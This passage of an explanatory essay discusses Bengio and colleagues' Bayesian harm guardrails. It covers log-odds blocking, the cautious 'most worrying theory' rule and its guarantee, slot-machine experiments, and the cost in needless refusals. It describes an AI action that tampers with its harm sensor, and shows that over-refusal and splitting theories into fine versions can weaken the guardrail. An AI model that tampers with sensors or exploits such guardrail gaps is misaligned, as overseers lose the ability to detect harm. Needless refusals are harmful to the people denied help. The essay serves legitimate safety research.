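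The calculation works for any statement, even an irrelevant one. If the Explainer had proposed "the operator's birthday is in June", the two cases would still add up to the right total, but they wouldn't explain it. A statement is useful only if it makes a large difference to the probability of harm. The system may also average over several sets of statements, which break down the same answer in different ways. A direct answer comes with no statements.

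Bengio and colleagues argue that these explanations must play a real part in producing the answer, because the probabilities of the statements feed directly into it and training penalises inconsistencies. They admit that the network may still contain information that it can't express in words. Their paper offers proofs and informal arguments, but no tests of a working system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

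The paper also changes the guardrail, which now compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by too much. An increase from 1% to 7.2%, for example, raises the log-odds by 2.04. Both probabilities are still averages over theories, but an explanation of the decision now has to account for the difference between them. Suppose the theory with a weight of 0.08 gives harm a probability of 0.9 whether or not the system answers. That theory supplies the whole average of 7.2% in both cases, so it doesn't affect the decision, and the guardrail releases the answer because the average doesn't change.

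### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), uses a more cautious rule. It describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging gives each member an equal vote, so the one who is right may be outvoted. If the committee instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can never underestimate the risk.

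Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure we are willing to accept. If α is less than δw, the rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure for any action.

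The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. This quantity starts at 1/w, and new data never raise it on average. As with the bound on hypercompression, the probability that a positive quantity of this kind ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δw. Since δw is more than α and the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always stays on the list.

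A simpler version applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. It picks the theory with the highest posterior weight times probability of harm. Given enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Let α be 0.01 in our two harm checks. In the first, the theory with a weight of 0.08 stays on the list, so the guardrail's figure is 90% instead of 7.2%, and that theory is the reason for the refusal. In the second, all four theories stay, the figure is 6%, and any of the four can serve as the reason. If the operators protect the backups, the guardrail still blocks the update because of the next theory, and so on until they have dealt with all four.

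### The cost in needless refusals

Suppose the worrying theory in the first check had a weight of 0.02. The average would be 1.8%, well under the limit, but the cautious rule would still block the update. If the weights are right, 98% of such refusals are unnecessary.

The guarantee usually requires an α far smaller than 0.01. If the true theory has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and we accept a 1% chance of failure, α has to be below about 10⁻⁸. A theory with slightly more than that share of the weight could then block an action on its own.

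Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten on-or-off features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The 1,024 possible lists are the theories. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds random noise. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so seeking large payouts conflicts with safety. Each game lasts up to 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

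When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also very little reward, even with a lenient limit on harm. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. With 1,024 equally likely lists and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range.

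The average prevented all explosions when the limit was strict but allowed many when it was looser. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list often failed with a limit of 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Our limit of 5% would still allow a 72% chance. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for the system's whole period of use.

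Nobody has yet found a general bound on the number of needless refusals. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest, as one remedy, letting the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. The cautious rule also takes more computation, because the guardrail has to search for the most worrying theory at every decision.

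The rule can even be less cautious than the average, because its result depends on how finely the theories are divided. Suppose the world model splits the theory with a weight of 0.08 into 1,000 slightly different versions weighted 0.00008 each. With α at 0.01, none stays on the list. The guardrail's figure drops from 90% to zero, while the average is still 7.2%. The guarantee still holds, because each version now has a smaller prior weight and so requires a smaller α. But a designer would have to know how finely the world model divides its theories before choosing α, and a network that writes in plain English can produce many versions of the same idea.

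### Whether every refusal should point at one theory

When a refusal points to a single theory, people can look for evidence against that theory, design an experiment to test it, or change the action so that the theory no longer predicts harm. They may also notice if the theory is absurd.

The cautious rule can block dangerous actions that an average would allow. The 2024 paper considers two theories that agree on all the data so far. In one, "harm" means that something bad has happened; in the other, that a sensor has recorded something bad. They differ only about actions that tamper with the sensor. If the first theory has a weight of 0.03 and treats tampering as certain harm, the average probability of harm is 3%, and a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. The cautious rule blocks the first attempt, and the operators can see exactly why.

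On the other hand, a guardrail that averages over theories could become more dangerous if it had to identify a single cause before refusing. If it blocked an action only when the probability of one route to harm exceeded 5%, it would allow the update in the second check, even though the risk is 6% under every theory. It would also allow an action with a 30% probability of harm under each of 20 equally weighted theories if the route to harm were different in each, since the probability of each route again averages to only 1.5% across the theories.

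The cautious rule avoids this problem but blocks many harmless actions, and blocking isn't always the safe choice. Refusing to answer a medical question, for example, can hurt someone. Bengio and colleagues assume for their 2026 guardrail that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and they say other situations need a separate analysis.

Under the cautious rule, too, some decisions can't be traced to one theory. In the table of three actions, the rule also recommends C, which neither theory ranks first, because C's highest probability of harm is 3%, compared with 8% for A and B.

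I think it would be better to require only that every refusal come with a breakdown whose entries add up to the figure that triggered it, including one for approximation error. The breakdown would have one main entry in the first harm check and four equal ones in the second. Producing it wouldn't change which actions the guardrail blocks. The hard part is deciding which theories belong in the same entry, because two theories can agree on how an accident starts and disagree about everything that follows.
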